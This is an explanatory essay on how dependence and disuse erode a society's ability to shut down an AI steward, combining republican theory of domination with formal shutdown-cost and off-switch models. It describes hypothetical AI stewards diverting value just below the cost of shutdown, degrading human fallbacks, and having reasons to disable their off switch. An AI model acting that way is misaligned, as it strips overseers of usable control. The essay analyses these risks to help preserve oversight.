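# How dependence and disuse erode the power to shut down an AI steward

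## The power to shut down an AI steward, and two ways to lose it

An AI steward is an AI system, or a group of systems, that runs important parts of a society on people's behalf. It might assign hospital beds, balance a power grid, pay out welfare benefits or draft the laws that a parliament votes on. A steward in the older sense manages an estate for an owner who can dismiss him. Some people would likewise accept a capable and well-meaning AI steward only if humans keep the power to stop the whole system (a shutdown) and to reverse or block any of its decisions (an override).

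The problem with these terms emerges over time. Suppose the steward does its work well for twenty years. The old staff have left, the hospitals and the grid no longer run without it, and nobody has ever used the switch. The law may still give people the right to stop the steward, and engineers may still be able to cut its power within a minute. But people may be unable to dismiss it because they depend on it as a patient depends on a ventilator.

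### The kindly master

The reason for wanting a switch even on a well-meaning steward comes from republicanism, a tradition of political thought that runs from ancient Rome through the English and American revolutions and has little to do with modern parties of that name. Republicans hold that a person is free only when nobody dominates them. Philip Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, explains domination with a case that goes back to the Romans, a slave with a kindly master. The master lets the slave do much as he likes, but could change his mind at any time. The slave is still dominated, because domination is being subject to another's power to interfere at will, even if the other never uses that power badly.

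In Pettit's best-known definition, from 1997, one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. "Arbitrary" here means that the powerful party can interfere or hold back as it pleases, and that nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people affected as they themselves judge them. In the 2024 statement, Pettit also treats domination as a matter of degree, which varies with how lasting the power is and how difficult or dangerous it would be for the powerful party to use it.

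The main rival view, which Isaiah Berlin made famous, counts people as free so long as nobody interferes with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* notes the awkward consequence that a slave who learns to read his master's moods, and so suffers less interference, would grow freer over time. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies the republican idea to AI, adds that because the slave adjusts his conduct in advance to suit the master, the master controls him without having to interfere.

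Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applied this argument to the hope that a superintelligent AI might be good to us. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that with luck the machines might keep people as pets. Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. In his view, people would not be free even if the AI were guaranteed never to want to harm anyone, because it could do harm if it wanted to. He reads Pettit as holding that rule in people's interests is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it.

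An off switch in human hands is supposed to put an AI steward in the position of Bob, in an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows from Pettit. Andrea gives Bob the keys to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return them only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob has power over Andrea, but he does not dominate her, because he holds that power on her terms and answers to her for it. Pettit sets further conditions on what counts as popular control of a government. In the example, though, Andrea loses almost nothing by taking the keys back.

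According to the same entry, republicans try to make the master less of a master, rather than a better person, by curbing his arbitrary power or reducing his subjects' dependency on him. A shutdown switch is an attempt to curb the steward's power, but it does not reduce dependency, and a society that installs one can still depend more on the steward every year.

### A steward that obeys and still cannot be stopped

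Sparrow doubts that a switch would work on a superintelligence, since such a system could outwit anyone who tried to use it. AI researchers study this problem as corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by those entitled to order it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) listed four requirements for a corrigible system. It should tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least report the fault. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct or stop it, even as it modifies itself or builds new subsystems.

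Corrigibility does not arise by default, because a system pursuing almost any goal will achieve less of it if someone switches it off. Soares and colleagues studied a small model in which an agent acts, programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. They proved that the agent can have a reason to prevent the press if the reward for obeying the button is too low, and to provoke it if the reward is too high. Developers now ask for corrigibility in deployed systems. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude generally to accept correction from legitimate human oversight. Anthropic concedes there that asking this is uncomfortable, since Claude might end up disagreeing on ethical grounds.

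A steward could meet all four demands and still be one that nobody dares to stop. The 2015 model treats the button press as an event with a certain probability and has no term for what the people who press it would lose. One could extend the fourth demand so that preserving people's ability to stop the system includes preserving the staff and skills they would need after a shutdown. But Soares and colleagues had subsystems and self-modification in mind. Under the extended version, the steward would also have to keep people able to do without it, which is expensive and undermines most of the reasons for employing it.

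An off switch can fail in at least three ways. The AI may resist. Stopping it may have consequences that people can't bear. Or people may go so long without trying to stop it that they lose the ability, or the accepted right, to do so. Resistance is a problem with the machine and has a large technical literature. The subject here is the other two failures, which can happen even if the AI is obedient. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to separate them from resistance. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and points out that people can lose it without any AI gaining it.

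People can keep formal control of an AI steward after losing usable control. Formal control is a legal right and a technical means to shut the steward down or override it, however much people would lose by doing so. Usable control is formal control that its holders could and would exercise if the steward turned against their interests. The shutdown cost is what people lose by stopping the steward, including both the disruption of the changeover and the poorer service afterwards. The fallback is the people, skills, older systems or rival suppliers that would take over the steward's work. Dependence is reliance that raises the shutdown cost. Disuse means leaving the control unexercised for a long time, which can erode a power even if nobody repeals it, as happened to several royal vetoes.

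Disuse also results from success, because the better a steward behaves, the less practice people get at stopping it. Anthropic writes that it hopes its oversight of Claude's values will rarely if ever need to go against Claude's own considered ethics, since that should happen only if something has gone wrong. Any designer of a well-behaved steward would hope for something similar.

### The hospital network

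A hypothetical network of twelve hospitals puts an AI in charge of its daily operations. The AI assigns beds, draws up staff rotas, orders drugs and decides which patients go to which theatre. The network's board keeps the legal right to shut the AI down and has a working switch to do it.

In the first year, a shutdown would cause a week of disruption. The former schedulers still work there, the old software still runs, and the ward sisters remember how to find a bed by telephone. By the tenth year, the schedulers have retired and the licence for the old software has lapsed. The network also treats a third more patients in the same buildings, because the AI schedules the operating theatres so tightly. Going back to human scheduling would now mean cancelling operations for months, and some patients would die waiting. Much of this dependence consists of real benefits that patients would not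 want to give up.

Dependence then leads to disuse. A practice shutdown in the first year cost the board some overtime. In the tenth year it would mean cancelling operations, so the board puts the drill off, and then stops scheduling it. After a few more years, no one on the staff has ever run a ward by hand. Nor is anyone sure who may give the order, or what would happen to a manager who gave it and turned out to be wrong. Disuse also deepens dependence. Without practice, the changeover is slower and more dangerous, so a shutdown would do even more harm, and the case for skipping the next drill gets stronger.

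Suppose the AI now starts closing small maternity units that local people want to keep. The board can still order a shutdown, but that would do far more harm than the closures. It would be better to override only the decision to close a unit, as long as the network still employs somebody who can work out, without asking the AI, how reopening it would affect the other eleven hospitals.

### From Butler's machines to states that need no citizens

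The idea that dependence can amount to servitude is older than computers. On 13 June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler signed "Cellarius". Butler, who later developed its ideas in the novel *Erewhon*, pictured machines evolving under human care until they held the real supremacy over the world. People would then be to machines what dogs and horses are to people. Butler thought people would probably be better off under the machines' "beneficent rule" than in their present wild state.

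The letter ends by calling for the destruction of every machine. To the reply that this is impossible as things stand, Butler answers that if people cannot give the machines up, their servitude has already begun, and they are "absolutely acquiescent" in it. But depending on something is not enough to make people its slaves. Nineteenth-century Britain could not have given up ploughs or sewers either, and these had no will of their own. For Pettit, natural obstacles and other impersonal constraints can reduce what people are able to do, but only an agent, whether a person or a corporate body, can dominate them. An AI steward would make thousands of decisions about people a day, while a steam engine makes none, so Butler's inference is much stronger for the steward than for the machines he knew, at least if such a system counts as an agent in Pettit's sense.

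Butler also expected the machines to depend on people. He thought they would treat people kindly because they would need people to build, feed and mend them. A recent argument about AI starts from a similar idea and concerns what happens when that need goes away.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they cannot function without them. People steer institutions openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because economies and states run on human work and thought. A state needs taxes, workers and soldiers, so it has reason to educate its people and give them some say. Its police and soldiers are people who can refuse an order. The paper's main contrast is the rentier state, which lives on oil revenue or similar income and can listen less to citizens whose taxes it does not need. A state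 that drew its revenue from AI companies, and ran its offices and security forces with AI, would need its citizens much less than a rentier state does. Elections and oversight boards could continue, and people could remain sovereign in name, while the boards struggled to exercise any real control over the systems that carried out policy.

The power to shut down a steward therefore weakens as people come to need the steward more, because stopping it does them more harm. It also weakens as the institutions around the steward need people less, because those institutions have less reason to keep the switch working or to obey whoever uses it. The paper also describes how the fallback of human skill can erode before a machine has fully taken over a job. Once the job looks likely to be automated, workers stop training for it and firms stop paying for the training. A firm that keeps close human oversight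 anyway risks losing business to competitors that do not.

The claim about incentives is plausible, and the rentier state is a real pattern, but oil states still employ human soldiers and clerks, so they are only partial evidence for the claim. Kulveit and colleagues remark that the influence of human participation is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen it absent. For the same reason, nobody can yet measure how much of states' good behaviour depends on participation rather than on constitutions, habit or conscience.

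Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an organisation can hold the legal authority and physical access to stop a system and still find it harder and harder to intervene, because it has no workable alternative. Their test is whether delegation "remains reversible in practice", which a nominal right to withdraw it does not satisfy. They do not think this loss of control is inevitable, because independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and rehearsed changeovers can all make stopping easier. They also list six factors that affect the capacity to intervene, including how far important functions rely on the system and how much independent fallback there is. But they put no numbers on these factors and give no rule for combining them, so the hospital board cannot use the list to work out in which year its right to stop the AI became nominal.

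## Formal models of a shutdown option that costs more each year

The hospital board could estimate how usable its control still is by simple subtraction. Let V be the value of life under a faithful steward, meaning one that goes on serving people as well as it can. Let F be the value of life under the fallback once that is running normally, and let T be the cost of changing over. People who shut the steward down give up V and get F − T, so the shutdown cost is

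D = V − (F − T).

All three quantities must cover the same period and use the same units, which is awkward when one of them includes cancelled operations.

Suppose the steward stops being faithful and diverts an amount x, so that life under it is worth only V − x. The diverted value might go to the company that owns the AI, to an official who has captured it, or to some project of the AI's own. People who consider only their own welfare should shut it down when F − T > V − x, or equivalently when x > D. The steward can therefore divert almost D and stay in place. This leaves people with barely more than F − T, which is all the switch guarantees them, however large V has become.

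A well-informed steward can take at most D from a well-organised public. A steward that is unsure of D will probably take less than it thinks it could. A public that does not notice the diversion, or can't agree on what to do about it, may lose more than D. Overrides help because if people can reverse a single bad decision for much less than D, the steward can take no more than that smaller amount through that decision.

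### School budgets and bad defaults

The same arithmetic applies to local elections. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official, such as a school superintendent, who proposes a budget that residents can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a default level that the law fixes in advance. The superintendent wants the largest budget that half the voters will accept.

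In an example with invented figures, a voter wants the schools to spend 100 and dislikes a shortfall as much as an equal excess. If a "no" vote means spending of 80, she will accept any budget up to 120. If it means 40, she will accept up to 160. If it means zero, she will accept up to 200, twice what she wants, to avoid having no schools.

Romer and Rosenthal proved a general version. When the default is below what the median voter wants, and the same taxes pay for the default and the proposal, lowering the default never lowers the budget that passes and may raise it. When the default is at or above the median voter's ideal, the superintendent cannot get a majority to approve an increase. They concluded that most voters may be better off if the superintendent can levy some tax without their approval, because a "no" vote then leaves them with tolerable schools.

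The superintendent need not be greedy to do this. Romer and Rosenthal allow that such an official may sincerely believe the service is important for the community's welfare. An AI steward could also divert value with good intentions, for instance by running the hospitals to help patients live as long as possible when they would rather have shorter waits.

Oregon later changed its default, which allowed a test. Before 1987 many school districts there had a default of zero or close to it. From 1987 to 1990 a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in cash terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the default. Residents could vote "no" under both rules, but doing so left them with a better fallback under the safety net. This is encouraging for efforts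 to keep a steward in check, although a school levy is a small and familiar decision compared with stopping a hospital system.

In Romer and Rosenthal's model the superintendent has no influence over the default, but a steward that plans the hospitals' training budget and advises on whether to renew the licence for the old software helps to determine F. It could weaken the fallback without meaning any harm, by cutting what looks like waste.

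Harsanyi (1962), in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining*, argued that a measure of one party's power over another must include, besides its effects, what it costs the first to use that power and what it costs the second to refuse. A measure based only on effects would rate the board's switch very highly, because pressing it stops the AI. Baldwin, in *Inter-nation influence revisited*, illustrated the cost of using power with the Vietnam War. He wrote that few people would think the American attempt at influence appropriate if it succeeded only at the cost of anarchy at home.

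In Harsanyi's account, D is the cost to people of using their power over the steward. If shutdown is also their only way of refusing something, D is the cost of refusal too, which Harsanyi calls the strength of the steward's power over them. A rise in D then weakens people's power over the steward and strengthens its power over them. Some philosophers go further and treat the cost of leaving as a measure of domination. Harsanyi proposed a separate measure for cases where each side can put pressure on the other, so this reading fits best where people have no less costly way to bargain than shutdown.

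### How sure people must be before they press

People will rarely know for certain that the steward has turned against them. Let p be the probability that it will do serious harm, and L the loss that a shutdown would avert. Keeping the steward is worth V − pL on average, while stopping it is worth F − T. Shutdown is the better choice only if pL > D, so people should shut the steward down once p exceeds D/L.

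The figures below are an illustration, with L set at 200 throughout.

| Stage | V | F | T | What shutdown leaves (F − T) | D | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 150 | 145 | 5 | 140 | 10 | 5% |
| Middle | 150 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 60 | 30% |
| Late | 150 | 70 | 10 | 60 | 90 | 45% |

The steward's quality and the damage it could do are the same in every row. A 20% chance of serious harm would easily justify a shutdown at the early stage, but not at either later stage. At the late stage, a board that is 40% sure of harm can expect to lose 80 by waiting and 90 by shutting the steward down, so it waits, which is the right choice on these numbers. If anyone made a mistake, it was letting the fallback go years earlier.

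Reaching the later thresholds also requires much stronger evidence. Suppose the board initially puts the chance that the steward is dangerous at 1%, and has an alarm that goes off for nine in ten dangerous stewards and one in ten safe ones. If the alarm goes off, the probability rises to about 8%, which is enough to act on at the early stage but far too low afterwards. To get from 1% to 45%, the board would need evidence that is 81 times as likely if the steward is dangerous as if it is safe.

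If L is smaller than D, no evidence is strong enough to justify a shutdown. At the late stage, the board should tolerate a harm of 80 even if it is certain the harm will occur. This is the earlier result about diversion, with p equal to 1.

In a hospital network with no working fallback, some of the worst cases come from stopping the steward. So even if averages are the wrong way to think about catastrophes and people should give extra weight to avoiding the worst case, that wouldn't necessarily lower the threshold for shutdown. It would if the worst case always came from keeping the steward.

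### The off-switch game when pressing has a price

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the best-known formal model of shutdown, leaves this cost out. It describes a robot that is considering an action but does not know exactly how much good or harm, u, the action would do a human. The robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. A robot that is off is worth 0 to her, so a rational human who knows u allows the action if u is at least 0 and otherwise presses the switch.

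The robot in this game wants what is good for the human, so her decision is useful to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can never do worse by waiting for her decision, and does strictly better if it thinks u could be either positive or negative. They also found that the incentive to wait can disappear when the human makes enough mistakes, and gave the example of a driverless car, which should not offer a toddler an off switch.

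If the human loses D by pressing the off switch, she gets u when she allows the action and −D when she stops it, so she stops only actions with u < −D. Actions with u between −D and 0 go ahead, even though they harm her and the robot gave her the chance to stop them.

Suppose u is equally likely to fall anywhere between −100 and 100. When D is 0, she blocks every harmful action, which leaves her 25 better off on average than if she let everything through. When D is 10, she blocks 90% of harmful actions and her average gain falls to about 20. When D is 60, she blocks 40% and gains 4. When D is 90, she blocks 10% and gains 0.25.

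None of this upsets the theorem. If the robot counts D among the human's losses, it still can't do worse by waiting for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the value of "off" at 0 only for convenience, so one can recover their result by measuring every action against life after a shutdown. But "harmful" then means worse than a shutdown. As the fallback decays, fewer actions are harmful in that sense, and a perfectly deferential robot can do more damage without the human ever having a reason to stop it. (Deference is less secure than the theorem suggests in any case. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) contains a proof that an AI may have reason to disable its switch when it and the human each see only part of the situation.)

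The more recent *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) does include a cost of intervention. In its model, a supervisor who relies on her own prior beliefs stops an action only if she expects its payoff to be below minus the cost of overseeing it. This is the same inequality as u < −D, with an expected value in place of a known one.

Tong's example is a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. The grasp is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if its bracket is broken. The operator puts the chance of a broken bracket at 30%, expects a gain of 49, and lets the robot go ahead. If stepping in is free, she does so when that chance is above 34%. With a fee of 400, Tong's formula raises the threshold to 65%.

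The robot in the example has already detected with its sensors that the bracket is broken. If the operator can treat a request for oversight as a reliable sign of danger, she will stop the grasp whatever she believed beforehand. A steward that honestly reported its own faults would therefore greatly help its overseers, but its honesty would not lower the cost of acting on the report. If stepping in cost more than 840, the operator would do better to let the load fall. Shutdown in Tong's game also lasts only one round and does no lasting damage, so its cost is closer to that of an override than to that of shutting down a hospital network's scheduler.

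In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), the human can overrule the AI only if the AI asks first. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forced intervention is too burdensome or not feasible, and they accept that safety then relies on the AI submitting to oversight voluntarily. They sought incentives that would make it do so, and such incentives may well work. Still, people who can stop their steward only when it agrees are in much the same position as the slave with the kindly master.

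### Why waiting raises the price

The table assumes that the fallback gets worse. In 1980, David Collingridge, who wrote about the social control of technology, gave a general reason to expect something like this. Genus and Stirling quote his argument in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early on, people can control a technology but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do know, "control has become costly and slow".

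*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later the harms were obvious, but so much else depended on cars that changing them meant changing many other things too. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the difficulty partly to politics, because groups with an interest in keeping a technology form around it.

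In terms of the formula, people learn more about p while D rises. An AI steward could be a harder case than the car, because drivers could eventually see the smog, whereas each year of good service from a steward gives people a reason to lower their estimate of p. Their estimate of pL then falls while D rises. Some of that confidence will be justified, but some may rest on luck.

Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo easily. He called such decisions "corrigible", using the word for choices about technology, not for a machine's disposition. Genus and Stirling stress his further advice to keep several options open and to favour many small units over a few large ones. The twelve hospitals, for example, might use three different AI schedulers and leave scheduling at one hospital to human staff.

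Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can tell how much of it to buy without the forecasts that Collingridge thought impossible. The objection is a good one, but a rough calculation partly answers it. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the board will some day be 40% sure the steward is dangerous. With the late-stage fallback, the board would do nothing and expect to lose 80. With the early-stage fallback, it would shut the steward down and lose 10, which is 70 better. Keeping the early-stage fallback in good order is therefore worth up to a tenth of 70, or 7, which is nearly 5% of everything the steward provides. If the chance is one in a hundred, it is worth less than 1. Croy is right that in the early years nobody knows which probability to use.

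Markets can also raise D. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled rival technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. Chance events can put one ahead, and the economy may then become locked in to a technology that is not necessarily the most efficient and that ordinary taxes and subsidies cannot easily shift. If an AI scheduler improves with every hospital that joins, V rises. Its rivals lose customers and fall behind, so F falls. Both changes raise D, and so does the loss of staff skills, which experiments can measure. Arthur found that rational expectations can make lock-in worse. In this example, a hospital that expects its neighbours to join has one more reason to join itself.

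Economists also worry about the hold-up problem, in which one party spends money on something useful only in its dealings with a particular partner, and the partner then demands better terms, knowing that the money is gone. Suppose the network spends 40 on rebuilding its records and theatres around one company's steward, and would have to spend the same again to switch to an equally good rival. The company has to match the rival's price before the network commits, but can charge almost 40 more afterwards. The AI may be entirely faithful throughout, because the company that owns it diverts the value.

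Buyers who see hold-up coming can protect themselves with long contracts or a second supplier, which should slow the rise in D. But a hospital that pays for a second supplier bears the whole cost, while everyone benefits if the country can still stop a steward that runs all its hospitals. Left to themselves, hospitals will probably buy too little of this protection.

D can also fall. Better tools for moving data would reduce T, and a rival AI might do the job nearly as well as the steward. With F at 140 and T at 10, D is 20 and the threshold is back down to 10%. The rival helps only if it does not have the same fault as the steward. Two schedulers built on the same underlying model could go wrong together, and then the fallback is whatever the staff can do by hand.

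### Who bears the cost, and who holds the switch

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) looked at why the people in charge might refuse to accept D. They used STPA, a hazard analysis method from safety-critical industries in which an analyst draws the system as a set of controllers, signals and controlled processes, then looks for ways control could fail. In one scenario, the controllers recognise that they ought to take an AI offline but are unwilling to do it.

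Barrett and colleagues trace this unwillingness to dependence of several kinds:

- economic, where an organisation relies on the AI for revenue or for an edge over competitors
- operational, where taking the AI offline would disrupt critical infrastructure or services
- political, where powerful people have invested heavily in AI and resist anything that would limit their returns
- psychological, where decision-makers have committed money and reputation to a project and find it hard to admit that it has gone wrong

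Operational dependence belongs in D because patients bear the loss when a service stops, and much economic dependence belongs there too. An investor's lost returns or a minister's embarrassment is mostly a private loss and so mostly falls outside D, but the person holding the switch may care about it more than about the patients. Psychological dependence affects p instead, because people who have staked their reputation on the steward will tend to underestimate the chance that it is dangerous. A board could therefore leave the steward running even when pL is well above D for the public. Barrett and colleagues derived these categories by reasoning about how control could fail, not by counting incidents, so the list doesn't show how common each kind is.

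They also describe officials who relax safeguards after a quiet period, taking the absence of accidents as proof that nobody needed the safeguards.

### When an unused switch still deters

Judging the switch only by whether people would press it may be unfair, because a power can also work when others expect its holder to use it. The political scientist Carl Friedrich wrote about such anticipated reactions in 1937. A minister who thinks parliament would reject a bill does not introduce it, so parliament gets its way without a vote. Robert Dahl's account of power required some positive action by the power holder, and Nagel (1968), in *Some questions about the concept of power*, objected that this leaves out the kind of influence Friedrich described. Twenty years without a shutdown might mean that the switch is useless, or equally that the steward has behaved well because it expected people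 to use the switch if it didn't.

Which of these is true depends on what the steward expects people to do. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied threats and bargaining, emphasised that a threat has little force if carrying it out would hurt the person making it, unless something commits them to follow through. Suppose D is 60 and the steward diverts 30. People would lose 60 by pressing the switch and save only 30, so a steward that knows this has little reason to expect them to press it. If it diverted 80, they would gain by pressing. An unused switch can therefore deter diversions larger than D, but it gives little protection against smaller ones, and it deters less as the fallback decays.

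People can sometimes do better than this by committing themselves in advance. A law might suspend the steward automatically after a defined breach, so that no frightened official has to make the decision. But such a rule would also close hospitals over a false alarm, and a legislature that foresaw this might repeal it first. Schelling also saw that a threat can work if it leaves something to chance. Suppose the steward's owner stands to lose 500 from a shutdown and to gain 30 from a diversion. A 10% chance that an angry public would shut the steward down whatever the consequences should deter the owner.

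This assumes that somebody minds the shutdown. A company could lose revenue, and an official could lose a career. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, discussing earlier work by Soares and his co-authors, say that one way to make an AI corrigible is to make it indifferent to being switched off. Threatening to switch off such an AI won't deter it. If it is doing harm because it is mistaken about what people want, the switch will help only when somebody presses it and incurs D. An AI that does mind can be deterred, but it also has a reason to interfere with the switch.

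Deterrence also depends on the steward, or its owner, still believing that people might shut the steward down. A recent shutdown would be good evidence that they might. After decades without one, the steward would have to judge from other signs. If it manages the rotas and the payroll, it already knows, for example, when the staff last practised running the wards by hand and whether the network still employs anyone who knows how.

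## Philosophical arguments: does a control too costly to use still prevent domination?

Sensible people will put up with a good deal of harm from a steward if they would lose a lot by shutting it down. Philosophers disagree about whether people in that position are still free, and much of their debate is about workers and employers.

Marta, an imaginary worker, packs fish in the only cannery on a remote island. Her contract lets her quit any evening, and no court would make her return. But she has no savings, the island has no aid for the poor, and the fare to the mainland is more than she earns in a year. If she quits, she will starve. The owner is a decent man who pays on time and has never threatened anyone. Does her right to quit stop him from dominating her?

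### The right to walk out

The view that such a control still prevents domination has some merit. The state would hunt down a runaway slave, but it would not hunt down Marta if she left. Circumstances may also change. If a second cannery opens, she can move there the next day without needing any new right. Likewise, a society that had kept its switch could use it as soon as a better fallback appeared.

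Marta would also pass a test of power that the philosopher Niko Kolodny formulated but did not endorse. As Simpson (2017) describes it in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, a person passes the test if what they will would happen, with everything else held fixed as far as possible. Marta would quit if she willed it, and the AI would stop if the hospital board willed a shutdown.

The owner knows that Marta won't quit, because she would starve if she did. Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, consider an employer who threatens to fire a worker unless she dresses as he likes. In a perfectly competitive labour market, she would leave for a firm that paid her the full value of her work, and the employer, foreseeing this, would not make the threat. But Marta would dress as she was told, because her right to quit protects her only from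 treatment worse than starvation.

Nineteenth-century American labour republicans made the same complaint about wage work in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) quotes one who wrote that, because a few people owned the land and tools, the worker could not produce "without giving himself a boss, or master". A formal right to leave is better than none, but it gives workers little protection against an employer who knows how much they would lose by leaving.

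### What Pettit asks of popular control

Pettit's *On the People's Terms* (2012) sets a higher standard for control over a state. People must have influence over the state that is individualized, unconditioned and efficacious, and that influence must push the state in a direction they find acceptable. Influence is individualized if every citizen has an equal share in it, unconditioned if it does not depend on the government's permission, and efficacious if it determines what the government does.

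When using a control would do its holder too much harm, the control mainly loses efficacy. Marta's right does not constrain anything the owner does short of starving her. Similarly, a switch gives little protection against diversions smaller than D if pressing it means losing D.

People's influence is also conditional if someone else can change how hard the control is to use. If a storm sank the cheap ferry, nobody is keeping Marta on the island. If the owner bought the ferry and raised the fare, she can leave only when he allows it. An AI steward that plans staff training and advises on the old software is in the owner's position. Even if it kept the fallback in excellent order, people would have a usable control only with its permission.

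Control also becomes unequal, because some people depend on the service more than others. In *Lovett's Conception of Non-Domination and Its Implications for Distributive Justice*, Cotton mentions an employee wealthy enough to do easily without the job. If she worked next to Marta, the two could have identical contracts, but only the wealthy employee could afford to quit. If the hospital AI were shut down, rich patients could travel to another region, while people on dialysis might die. Each patient might have one vote on whether to shut it down, but the steward's owner would know that the dialysis patients could hardly ever vote yes.

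Simpson noticed that, oddly, a government could satisfy Pettit's conditions without holding elections. It could find out what people wanted in another way, perhaps from their web searches and social media posts, and turn these preferences into policy in a way that gave everyone equal influence. The conditions would be met so long as the people were ready to resist any departure from this procedure. A capable AI steward might be very good at reading preferences and weighing them equally. People's freedom would then rest on their readiness to resist, which dependence and disuse both weaken.

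Quitting also gives an employer very little guidance. Taylor (2016) emphasises that Pettit's theory relies heavily on voice. Bob, for example, can follow Andrea's wishes about her drinks cupboard because she has told him what they are. A steward's owner learns from a shutdown only that people would rather have the fallback, whereas an override concerns a particular decision and so is closer to an instruction. Regular use of a control also matters. John Danaher, writing for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, quotes Pettit's view that periodic elections recruit people to "an enterprise of collective self-assertion", which a switch left unused for twenty years does not do.

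### Domination that grows with the cost of leaving

In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), Lovett argues that people are dominated to the extent that they depend on a social relationship in which somebody else has arbitrary power over them. Dependence here means how much they would lose by leaving. Power is arbitrary to the extent that no effective and commonly known rules, procedures or goals constrain it.

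Cotton uses a newspaper stand in a busy station to explain what Lovett means by a social relationship. The customer pays the same price whether she is charming or rude, and she and the seller could each easily find someone else to trade with, so neither needs to think about how the other will react. Marta, by contrast, thinks about the owner's reactions all day. Since she would lose almost everything by leaving, how far he dominates her depends on how far rules constrain him.

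This account treats domination as a matter of degree, so it suits a control that decays slowly. If Marta saved enough to live on for a month, and later enough for six, she would become steadily harder to push around without ever crossing a line into freedom. Lovett argued for an unconditional basic income on these grounds, so that anyone whose boss dominates them could leave the labour market. A working fallback would similarly let a society leave its steward.

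Some critics object to putting so much weight on how hard it is to leave. Cotton argues that workers in a perfectly competitive market lose nothing by resigning, so Lovett's account would give little basis for criticizing how any boss there treats them. *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination* goes further, arguing that capitalists dominate workers even if a basic income lets the workers give up employment altogether. If that is right, making an AI steward easy to shut down would not be enough to prevent it from dominating people.

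Cotton also describes a factory that dumps waste on a poor farmer's land. The farmer can't persuade, sue or pay the factory's owner to stop. As Cotton reads Lovett, domination requires a social relationship, and two parties are in one only if each one's best course depends on what the other does. The owner's best course doesn't depend on what the farmer does, so on this view he isn't dominating the farmer. By the same reasoning, a steward would stop dominating people once nothing they did could affect it, which can't be right. The natural fix is to say a relationship exists if either party has to take account of the other.

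In later work, Lovett refers to an ability to frustrate people's choices. Pettit objects in *Freedom in the well-ordered republic* (2025) that this focuses too exclusively on choices, when freedom is also a property of persons. Marta might get her way in every choice for thirty years while one man still had the power to ruin her.

### When abuse is unlikely

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think freedom depends on how probable interference is. Simpson summarises this line of criticism as the claim that a version of the ordinary idea of freedom that accounts for the chance of interference over time captures everything valuable in the republican idea. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could overpower all his neighbours but spends his days alone, foraging and meditating. Kramer accepts that the giant dominates the neighbours but denies that this makes them any less free. On this view, Marta has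 lost very little freedom if there is only a one in a hundred chance that the cannery owner will ever abuse his position.

Pettit had already written in 1997, in a passage that Ingham and Lovett quote, that interference can be improbable but still accessible. The owner can interfere whenever he wants, even if he almost certainly won't. Pettit has since added that people cannot make themselves free by ingratiating themselves with the powerful. Marta would not become free by laughing at the owner's jokes, even if that made abuse less likely.

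Carter and Kramer reply that a worker who has to flatter her boss has lost the option of speaking her mind and keeping her job, and that this loss reduces her freedom on their view too. This is a good answer when she has to flatter him. But if he is so kind that she doesn't need to, they will say she has lost nothing, and the original disagreement remains.

Republicans do take probability into account. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, want protection to be as reliable as possible in each situation where the powerful party is hostile, however unlikely that situation is. Suppose Marta's employer has a 1% chance of turning hostile, and nothing would stop him if he did. Her cousin's employer has a 20% chance of turning hostile, but the cousin has savings and a union that would stop 95% of his attempts at abuse. Both women face a 1% chance of abuse, so they are equally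 free if only the overall probability counts. Republicans would call the cousin much freer, because her safety doesn't depend on her employer's goodwill.

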